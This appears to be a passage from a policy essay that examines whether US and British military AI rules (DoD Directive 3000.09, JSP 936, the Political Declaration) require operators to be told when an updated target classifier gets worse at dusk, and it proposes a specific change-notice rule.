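The department first promoted Responsible AI to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops use tools they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude partly supports him, since contractors complained about losing operators' hard-won comfort with AI. But comfort is a poor measure of effectiveness, because people can be comfortable with a system whose faults they haven't noticed.

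Other critics doubt that the rules require much. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive inadequate and cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through its senior review. When campaigners asked in 2023 whether any had gone through it since, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "periodically" make breaches hard to prove. Representative Don Bacon complained at a 2025 hearing that the department has plenty of principles and "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

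The vehicle classifier from the earlier example, whose new version was better on average but failed at dusk, is a fair test of both complaints.

Suppose the Pentagon installs the updated classifier in an armed drone. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, and competent testers would probably find the dusk failures. They might still decide that accuracy at dusk is not a "critical safety feature", especially since the classifier's average accuracy has gone up. Even if they decide it is critical and write a long report, nobody has to show the report to the drone's operators. A new senior review is unlikely, because the drone's mission and targets haven't changed.

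If the Pentagon installs the classifier on an analyst's workstation instead, the directive probably requires nothing. Under the toolkit, the project team would update the analysts' training and log their near misses, but it would face no obvious penalty for not doing so. The Political Declaration calls for both the analyst and her commander to understand the system's limits but sets no deadline.

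A British unit would be in a somewhat better position, because JSP 936 covers both installations. An inspector could argue that an analyst who has not heard about the dusk failures does not understand the system. But the unit could reply that she passed the annual course in January, and the inspector would find it hard to prove a breach.

So an American unit could switch to the new version at 0600 without telling its analysts and probably still comply with every binding rule. The critics are right that the rules are vague on this point.

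Delay is a much weaker objection to notices than to full retesting. Suppose the testers already have their results and need four hours to write the change notice, and 40 analysts each spend 20 minutes reading it and trying ten images. This takes about 17 hours of staff time and need not delay the release by more than a day. In the worked example, the notice led to nine more correct labels per 100 images, which would soon justify the time.

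Retesting can take far longer, and officials have good reason to avoid full testing after every small change. The counter-drone memorandum's exception for a material change is a sensible compromise if someone checks for new failures before deciding whether the change is material.

The same memorandum also shows that the Pentagon can write precise duties when it wants to. Every obstacle to approval must have a named owner, a timetable and a way to escalate it. An official who refuses a request must give reasons in writing, and if an approval authority has not acted within 30 days, the person who asked must notify the secretary's office. A rule on updates could be just as specific:

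> Before a new version goes live, the release officer sends every operator and commander a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Operators try at least ten of those cases within a week. If the release officer has not answered a fault report within ten days, the report goes to the service's test agency.

An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon by asking for the list, the drill results and the dates of the replies. The rule would not cover failures that testers missed, and a lazy release officer could send a list too long for anyone to read. The rule would also need an exception so that urgent repairs could go out first, with notice the same day.
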